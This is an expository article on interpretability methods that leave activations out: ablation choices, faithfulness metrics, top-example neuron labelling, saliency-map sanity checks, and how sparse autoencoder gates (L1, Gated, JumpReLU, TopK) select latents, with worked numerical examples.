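# Discarded Activations in Interpretability: Thresholds, Masks and Reconstruction Error

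## How explanations come to leave activations out

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used as a test case, carries 768 numbers from layer to layer for each token of text it processes, and larger models carry thousands. Nobody can read all of these numbers, so most methods describe only the strongest activity, the connections with the highest scores, or whatever a second, simpler network can reconstruct. Sometimes the omitted activity has no effect, but in other cases the model depends on it, and the description is wrong in a way that readers cannot see.

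### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running sum called the residual stream. ("Residual" here does not mean leftover error.) Each layer reads from the sum and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. A number that the next few layers don't use may therefore still affect a much later layer.

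Single entries of an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. The usual working assumption is that features, the properties that the model itself represents (such as "this text is in French"), correspond to directions in the space of activations. An activation h is then a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present.

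A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent more than n features in it by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this arrangement, called superposition, in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network with two dimensions kept only the two most important of five features when features were common, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when features were rare. Features stored this way interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five directions in a plane, each 72° from its neighbors. If two neighboring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction is 1.31. If only the second is present, the same reading is 0.31 instead of 0.

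A cut-off for small values removes much of the interference between features that share a dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: two features stored in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features exactly unless they occur together, which happens on only p² of inputs if each is present independently with probability p. A linear readout, which cannot cut anything off, never accounts for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. In networks of this kind, discarding weak signals is part of the computation. The idea that full-size language models store their features this way is a hypothesis, but much of the work on explaining them builds on it.

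### The kept part and the remainder

One can write any explained activation as a kept part plus a remainder:

a = k + r

The explanation describes k, and r is whatever it takes to get back to a. Methods differ in how they choose k.

The simplest method keeps the largest values in an activation and drops everything below a threshold, which requires only the activation itself. Another method keeps the components with the largest estimated contribution to the output. The estimate usually comes from a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each component. Researchers use this method when they look for a circuit, a small set of components said to carry out one task. The third method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The SAE's output is kept, and the remainder is its reconstruction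 error. Training determines what the dictionary omits. Many SAEs also select by size, using a gate that sets weakly active dictionary entries to zero.

What happens to the remainder afterwards matters just as much. An explanation can hide it by showing only k in the list or diagram, while the model still computes with all of a. The model's answers stay the same, so a correct answer is no evidence that the displayed part produced it. A researcher can instead delete the remainder from the forward pass, the computation from input to output, and see what the kept part achieves alone. *MechRL* (2026), a method for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, does this by running the model on an ordinary prompt but overwriting every connection outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt. Some diagrams keep the remainder visible as a node with no interpretation.

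### What goes in place of a deleted part

Ablation removes a component's activation from a network by replacing it with another value. It has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input.

The choice of replacement value changes what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations hold many facts, including that the sentence is English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component damages whichever of these it carries. Replacing its activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics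 are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs. Zero ablation also removes what is constant, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

Replacing a component's activation with a bad value can itself do harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that damages the model's output least. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and stop just before a name. If Mary and John are at a store and Mary gives someone an apple, the model should supply "John" as the recipient.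 For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the replacement, so a large effect after such an ablation is weak evidence about how much information the component held.

### Measuring the loss

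A common measure for dictionaries is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction, x̄ the mean activation and E an average over many inputs, then

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the mean every time scores 1. FVU concerns activations only. To measure the effect on behavior, researchers compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, P and Q, by their KL divergence:

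KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the model performs. For circuits it often takes the form of a ratio. Let m be a score on the task, N the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with all components ablated. Then

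faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Since the result depends on how large a circuit one allows, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluates the ratio at many circuit sizes. All of this is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call behavioral faithfulness: the same outputs. They set a stricter standard beside it, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. A circuit can pass the behavioral test by a route that the model does not take.

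Percentages from different measures cannot be converted into one another. Shi and colleagues found that writers had used "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance in activations, the share of influence in a diagram that passes through uninterpreted nodes, and the share of prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation.

### Size and importance can come apart

If an activation is (10, 0.5) and the next step multiplies its coordinates by weights (0, 8) and adds the results, the output is 0 × 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 4. Dropping the smaller coordinate keeps 99.75% of the activation's squared length (100 of 100.25), but the output falls from 4 to 0. Dropping the larger coordinate discards nearly all of the squared length but leaves the output at 4.

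If an activation has coordinates 10 and 0.5, and the output weights them by 0 and 8, a rule that selects coordinates by size keeps the 10 and drops the 0.5. A dictionary limited to one direction also keeps the 10 if it is trained to minimize squared error on activations like this one. A rule that selects by contribution multiplies each value by its weight, gets 0 and 4, and keeps the 0.5. If the output is the log-odds of one token over its only rival, setting the 0.5 to zero lowers that token's probability from 98% to 50%, a KL divergence of about 0.60 nats. Mean ablation would miss this effect if the second coordinate averages 0.5 over the reference inputs, because it would replace the 0.5 with the same value.

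*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. Methods that rank directions by variance do not account for this sensitivity.

GPT-2 small behaves much like the toy case. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the model's final layer. Removing the variation along both, while keeping their mean, did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions of highest variance, which hold 99% of the total, raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 29.3 to 269. When Quemy moved activations a fixed distance along the eight directions of highest variance, the output distribution changed by a KL divergence of 0.12, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight to which the output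 was most sensitive. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, however, variance is spread widely, and ranking directions by variance or by effect on the output gave similar results.

A dominant direction can also make FVU misleadingly low. FVU subtracts the mean first, so a coordinate that equals 10 on every input would not lower it, but in many language models the dominant direction also varies. A few dimensions take enormous values on certain tokens, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that up to 99.9% of the variance can then lie along one direction. If w₁ is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU of everything else is roughly the reported FVU divided by (1 − w₁). The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of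 the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

### Reasons to discard, and a reason for suspicion

A network's weights and the arithmetic that applies them already give a complete account of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation and accepts it as valid, but faults it for not being simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, meaning a shorter description that can be used to reproduce or predict the observations, so on their view an explanation that leaves nothing out does not yet explain the network.

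How much of the activations an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes explanations that describe what is in the model from those that are good enough for prediction or control. A classifier that detects a property from the activations may be good enough for prediction, but its success doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

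There is also evidence that models tolerate small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved activations from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. A small remainder therefore has little effect in the middle of a stable region but may change the output substantially at its edge. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are also more sensitive to disturbances along some directions than along others. These findings support the claim that some activity is noise, but they do not justify treating all small activity as noise.

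Rules for discarding activations may systematically favor some parts of a network's computation over others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on new data. In its last hidden layer, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%, although the output used both in the same way. A plot of the main directions of variance shows clear clusters for the linear property and little trace of the nonlinear one. Properties that a network learns earlier, or that appear more often in training, also account for more of the variance. A rule that keeps the largest part of the activity will therefore tend to keep the simple and common parts of the computation, which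 are also easier to explain neatly.

Selecting by effect on the output does not remove the problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) took several published circuits for the task with Mary and John, mean-ablated everything outside each one, and compared the circuits' answers with GPT-2 small's. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but gave the same wrong answer on only 11.4–41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. One circuit, found by training against the model's full output distribution, also failed to reproduce most of the model's errors.

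## Thresholds that decide which examples and pixels are shown

Some thresholds discard activations only after the model has run, so they don't affect its output. They select the few inputs or pixels that a person examines to work out what a part of the network does.

### Labels from the strongest examples

A neuron is one entry of an activation. A latent is one entry of an SAE's dictionary, together with its strength on an input. Researchers label both in much the same way. They run the network over many texts or images, sort the inputs by how strongly the neuron or latent responded, and ask a person or a language model what the top few have in common. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) note in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that one method for image networks uses only 15 images per neuron, and that a 2023 project gave GPT-4 only five text excerpts for each neuron it labeled.

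*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about this procedure. BERT is a 2018 language model that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about what a song means. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated the same neuron began with a date, and the most activating sentences from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

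The researchers then took the ten top sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. As a control, they did the same for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons, and added 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a shared property in each set, without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 82% of the random directions' sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. Coherent top examples were therefore no evidence that a neuron had a meaning in BERT.

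Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbors and resemble one another. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the collection. Differences between annotators contributed too, with one recording 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range in all four text collections, a trend that is hard to find from the top ten sentences alone.

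Later work also compared results with chance. The 2023 paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to intervene on. On most tasks, intervening on these neurons changed the model's behavior about as much as intervening on randomly chosen ones; the exception was neurons for numerical expressions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that SAE dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

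Some labeling pipelines still use only the highest-activating examples, while others also include weaker ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws on four text collections but builds each label from the ten highest-activating sentences. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, adds sequences sampled in proportion to their activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that the SAEBench pipeline marks tokens for the labeling model only if their activation exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum. A second model then uses the label to predict which of 14 other sequences activate the latent: two from the top, two from the activation-weighted sample and ten from random text. If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a label that fits only the strongest activations can miss both weighted examples and still score 12 out of 14, or 86%. *DECODE* (2026)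 instead divides each latent's activating examples into four bands of strength and takes five from each.

### Binarizing a unit at a high quantile

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the annotator with a fixed rule. In the image networks they studied, each unit produces a map of activations across the image. For each unit k, they set a threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image:

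P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

They enlarge the map to the size of the image and turn it into a mask Mₖ, which is 1 wherever the activation reaches the threshold and 0 elsewhere. They then compare this mask with human-drawn outlines L_c of each concept c, such as lamps or bicycle wheels, by intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

The unit takes the label of the best-scoring of about 1,200 concepts, provided the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since the mask and the outlines need to share only a little more than 4% of their combined area, summed over the images. Varying the threshold changed how many units received a label but not which networks came out as more interpretable.

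Human raters accepted 71% of the labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. But they judged each label against 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, so they could not have noticed a mismatch at lower activations.

Bau and colleagues also tried random directions, and their result appears to contradict the later one for BERT. They rotated the 256 units of that AlexNet layer into random mixtures, which preserves all the information in the layer, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. The two experiments used different kinds of network and different tests. Annotators in the BERT experiment could name any pattern they noticed, whereas a rotated AlexNet unit had to match a concept on a fixed list. The AlexNet result is good evidence that individual units in that network are more interpretable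 than random mixtures of them, but it does not show that the top 0.5% of a unit's activations are enough to describe the unit fully.

### What lies below the threshold

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect the top examples account for. They zeroed the channels of ResNet-50, another image classifier, one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each test image. They added up the sizes of these changes to get each neuron's total effect, and divided that total among the images, starting with those that activate the neuron most.

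| Images included, strongest first | Average share of a neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has seven or eight times the effect of an average one, so it makes some sense to look at those images first. But there are so few of them that a label fitted to them leaves more than 98% of the effect undescribed. The concentration also varies by depth. The top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect in the last group of layers and 12% in the first layer, where an even spread would give 10%.

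A neuron's lower activations can also correspond to different concepts from its high ones. One ResNet-50 neuron activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to its activations on all images. They test the description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new images.

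La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead cluster a neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges by strength and, for each range, search for the combination of three concepts that best matches the positions of its activations. Many labels for the weakest range were lists of colors, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". Untrained networks received the same kind of label in every range, so the researchers treat these labels as defaults that the search returns when there is no concept to find. In ResNet18, defaults made up 93% of the labels in the lowest range, 37% in the second, 1% in the third and none above that. In DenseNet161, where activations in the examined layer can be negative, defaults appeared mostly in the middle range, around zero.

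A threshold just above zero therefore loses little for naming concepts. A threshold at the top 0.5% also removes the intermediate ranges, where labels are specific. Some neurons became more specialized as activation rose, for instance from streets in general to streets in particular settings. Others responded to different concepts in different ranges, such as one that matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues manually inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study of only the top range put the figure at 31%. Both figures depend on which concepts an inspector considers related.

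A network may still use an activation range whose label is vague. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that uses the same clustering method, masked different activation ranges in a network's last feature layer. Masking the clusters' ranges changed predictions about as much as masking the narrow top range.

Weak activations are easier to interpret in SAE latents, at least in the clearest ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asks a judge to find the intruder, the one example that does not activate a latent, among several that do. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the activating examples came from the top tenth of the latent's range than from the bottom tenth, but for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75% even in the lower tenths. When the intruder instead came from a neighboring tenth of the same latent's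 range, judges did little better than chance. They did better with more distant tenths, so what a latent responds to seems to change gradually with its activation strength.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applies the same idea to interventions. It assigns each concept a band around the neuron's average activation on inputs that contain the concept, and changes the neuron's activation only when it falls within that band.

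### Counting latents that respond to one word

The number of examples inspected is itself a threshold. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for latents that respond to one word and its variants. Their detector examines the k tokens that activate a latent most and applies three criteria:

- The strongest activation v₁ must stand clear of the second, v₂, with (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ at least 0.3.
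- One word must fill at least 60% of the k places.
- That word must be complete, not a fragment.

In GPT-2 small, 219 latents passed with k = 5, 171 with k = 7 and 164 with k = 10. A latent with one dominant word followed by weaker, unrelated ones can pass on a short list but fail on a longer one. Rounding also affects the counts, because 60% of five places is exactly three, but 60% of seven is 4.2, so a word needs five places, or 71%.

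The paper's main analysis uses k = 20 and finds 364, more than double the count at k = 10. This figure comes from an earlier export of the activation data than the other three, so it is not directly comparable with them. The choice of criteria affects the count more than k does. Without the complete-word rule, the k = 20 count rises to 4,227.

Cho and colleagues tested whether such latents are necessary by subtracting a latent's contribution fᵢwᵢ from the residual stream wherever the latent was active. They then measured the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the latent's word. In 178 of 208 layer tests across five models, the logit fell significantly more than it did for control latents of similar strength.

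The median fall in the word's logit was 0.0024 in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaScope SAEs. If other logits stay fixed, these falls lower the odds of the word by about a quarter of a percent and 31%, respectively. Even with LlamaScope, the word's rank in a prediction read directly from the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of latents. These latents contribute to their words' scores, but removing any one of them often makes little difference to the model's prediction.

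Cho and colleagues selected latents for ablation by how closely their directions matched the model's input vector for a word, which requires no example activations, rather than from the top-k lists. As a further control, they ablated other latents with directions as close as possible to the word's vector. The single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers tested, but in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 and the single-token latents by 1.91. Much of the effect in that layer comes from pointing toward the word, whatever else the latent does. The ablations therefore support the importance of many word-aligned latents, but they do not validate a count based on top examples.

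### Clipped and gated heat maps

A saliency map colors each pixel of an image by its estimated influence on a classifier's answer. A few extreme pixels can stretch the color scale so far that the rest of the map looks blank, so researchers often clip the map by lowering every value above some high percentile to that percentile. If one pixel scores 100 and the others at most 1, clipping at 1 makes the others visible but hides that the first scored at least 100 times higher. A clipped map still shows where the influential regions are, but it is misleading for comparing their strength.

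Guided backpropagation discards more. Many networks pass values through ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The ordinary gradient travels backward only through units that were active. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever it is negative:

Rˡ = 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · 1[fˡ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹

Here Rˡ⁺¹ is the signal arriving from the layer above, fˡ is the unit's activation, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, each with weight 1, and the class score has a gradient of 3 with respect to one unit's activation and −3 with respect to the other's. The pixel's gradient is 0. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives 3, so the visualization highlights a pixel with no net effect on the class score.

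In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained model. In one test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network to over 95% accuracy on shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation maps did not change even when every weight was random. For a classifier trained on hand X-rays, the maps from the trained and fully random networks were virtually indistinguishable.

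The maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a one-layer network in which a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, but different ones are active at an edge, so edges stand out with almost any weights.

The way the maps were displayed affected how other methods were judged. For maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and rankings of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began, a change that a display without signs hides.

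*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that other factors can confound the tests' comparison between a trained model and a random one. On tasks designed to remove those factors, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, as the original tests did, that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomized weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector. Researchers also still check new methods by randomizing weights, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Given the objection, failing the test on one task may not show that a method fails on every task, but a map that stays the same when all the weights are random cannot explain what that network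 learned.

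## How sparse autoencoders decide which activations to keep

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation with a small number of latents, although its dictionary may contain tens of thousands. A gate sets the rest to zero. SAE designs differ mainly in where the gate's cutoff is and whether the gate changes the values that pass.

### From activation to reconstruction

An encoder first computes one number for each latent i, its pre-activation uᵢ. The gate turns the pre-activations into latent activations zᵢ, most of which are zero. A decoder then multiplies each dictionary direction dᵢ by its latent's activation and adds up the results:

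u = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

z = gate(u)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here x is the model's activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Training sets the encoder matrix W_enc, the two offsets b and the directions, which usually have length 1. Delisle and Tan, for example, used a dictionary of M = 3,072 latents for GPT-2 small and allowed 64 to be active at once, so the gate zeroes about 98% of the latents on every token.

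Gates can be compared using a small dictionary of five perpendicular directions of length 1, with offsets of zero. If an activation has pre-activations 5, 3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its squared length is 25 + 9 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 35.46. Keeping all five values would reconstruct the activation perfectly, so any error comes from the gate. In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so the losses from discarded values do not simply add up.

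### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Early SAEs for language models used a ReLU as the gate, which zeroes only negative pre-activations. All five values in the example would pass. These SAEs become sparse because of a second term in the training loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + … + |z_M|)

The L1 penalty adds λ to the training loss for every unit of latent activation. It is used in place of the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to train on.

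When the directions are perpendicular, each latent's best value can be found separately by minimizing (u − z)² + λz. The solution is z = u − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, which is called soft-thresholding. With λ = 2, the five values become 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and a ReLU SAE can produce them by lowering every encoder offset by 1. The squared error is 3.46, or 9.8% of the squared length. Only 1.46 of this comes from the three dropped values. The other 2.00 comes from underestimating the two values the SAE kept.

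This underestimation is called shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that the reconstructions of ReLU SAEs were systematically too short, and that a larger λ made them shorter still. Scaling the activations back up after training does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns.

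### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' remedy was to let one part of the encoder decide whether a latent is active and another part estimate its strength:

z = 1[u_gate > 0] · ReLU(u_mag)

The bracket is either 1 or 0, so a latent with a negative gate value is set to zero, whatever its estimated magnitude. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of u_gate, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes that reach the decoder. Because the bracket has no usable gradient, an extra loss term penalizes the error when x is reconstructed from the positive gate values alone. This trains the gate to keep useful latents.

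The gate and magnitude parts use the same direction in the activation and differ only in scale and offset, so together they act as a single threshold for each latent. For example, with equal scales, a magnitude offset of 0 and a gate offset of −0.85, values above 0.85 pass unchanged and lower values become zero.

On the open language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better at any given L0 (the average number of active latents per token) than ReLU SAEs with dictionaries 50% larger. They often needed only about half as many active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Their reconstructions were also close to the right length, with little shrinkage. Shi and colleagues attribute only a small part of the improvement to removing shrinkage and most of it to better directions. Human raters who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from found latents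 from both kinds about equally interpretable.

### JumpReLU thresholds

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, made the threshold an explicit part of the SAE. Each latent i has its own positive threshold θᵢ:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Some sparse autoencoders use a threshold because an encoder often returns a small positive number even when the property it detects is absent. A ReLU keeps these false positives. Lowering the encoder offset removes them but also reduces the activations for properties that are present, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the larger activations.

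The training loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of its strength. In the example, keeping a latent with pre-activation u reduces the squared error by u² but adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ, which is 0.85 when λ = 0.7225. The SAE keeps 5, 3 and 0.9 at full strength and drops 0.8 and 0.1, which together make up 1.8% of the squared length. This isn't directly comparable with the 9.8% for soft-thresholding, because three latents are active instead of two. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 would keep the same two latents as soft-thresholding and lose 4.1%.

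Learning θ requires a workaround because the gradient for a single activation is zero. Moving the threshold from 0.85 to 0.86 doesn't change the loss for this activation, because none of its values lies in between. Over many activations, some values lie in that range, so the average loss changes. The training procedure estimates that change from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. If values in the window reduce the squared error by more than λ on average, the threshold moves down, and if they reduce it by less, it moves up. The estimate is noisy if the window is very narrow and biased if it is wide.

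The threshold therefore depends on squared error alone, however much a latent's weak activations matter to the model's output.

On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at the same L0. Samples of latents from both were similarly interpretable. The JumpReLU dictionaries contained more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

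### TopK and BatchTopK

On each token, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive pre-activations and zeroes the rest. The researcher chooses k, and there is no sparsity penalty. With k = 2, the example keeps 5 and 3 unchanged and zeroes the other values, which account for 1.46 of the total sum of squares of 35.46, or 4.1%.

TopK's cutoff is the k-th largest pre-activation, so it varies from token to token. Suppose k is 2 and a token's pre-activations are 6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps 0.5 because it ranks second, but it would drop 0.9 on a token with two larger values. Whether a TopK latent is active therefore depends on which other latents respond to the same token.

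For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values overall. In a batch of these two activations, the four largest values are 6, 5, 3 and 0.9, so it keeps three latents for the first token and one for the second. The combined squared error is 0.95, compared with 1.51 for TopK. During training, a latent's activation therefore depends on which other tokens are in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, researchers replace the rule with one fixed threshold for all latents. Delisle and Tan, for instance, use a running estimate of the cutoff, computed during training, as the threshold.

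Latents can also go dead, meaning that they never make the top k. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction and has little chance to improve. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the latents in a large TopK dictionary can be dead. Gao and colleagues, who introduced TopK SAEs for language models, reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, partly by training the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

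### Choosing how many latents to keep

In each of these designs, the researcher must set either k or a penalty λ that determines L0 indirectly. Researchers usually train SAEs at several values and plot reconstruction error against L0. Researchers who compare designs on such a plot assume that all reasonably low values of L0 are equally valid, and that lower error at the same L0 means a better dictionary.

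Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of L0 on artificial activations built from known features. They used five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were present at once. Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five directions exactly. They then started another SAE at the correct directions with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from those directions. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a component of feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly acquire a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

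A simpler case shows why mixing features can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, both have strength 1, and the SAE may use one latent per token. If the two latents point along the correct directions, w₁ and w₂, the SAE drops one feature whenever both are present, giving a squared error of 1. If the second latent instead points along w₁ + w₂, the SAE can reconstruct each input perfectly with a single latent, but no latent represents feature 2 by itself.

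A larger test used 50 features, with an average of 11 present at once. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who chose between them using a plot of error against L0 would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training does not settle on it from any starting point.

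Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents but left many others correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still gave the right features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong. Starting high is therefore safer when the right value is unknown.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, since mixed latents share components with one another. This method found the correct L0 in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2B it selected the L0 at which small sets of latents best predicted known concepts, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. That conclusion depends on how well perpendicular artificial features represent a language model. There may also be no single best L0. Shi and colleagues cite a later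 synthetic test by Chanin in which the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the one at which latents were active on the right inputs.

### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong directions

Even the correct L0 does not guarantee the correct features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, so the directions overlapped heavily. Each feature was present with probability 0.00625, which meant that 20 were present at a time on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

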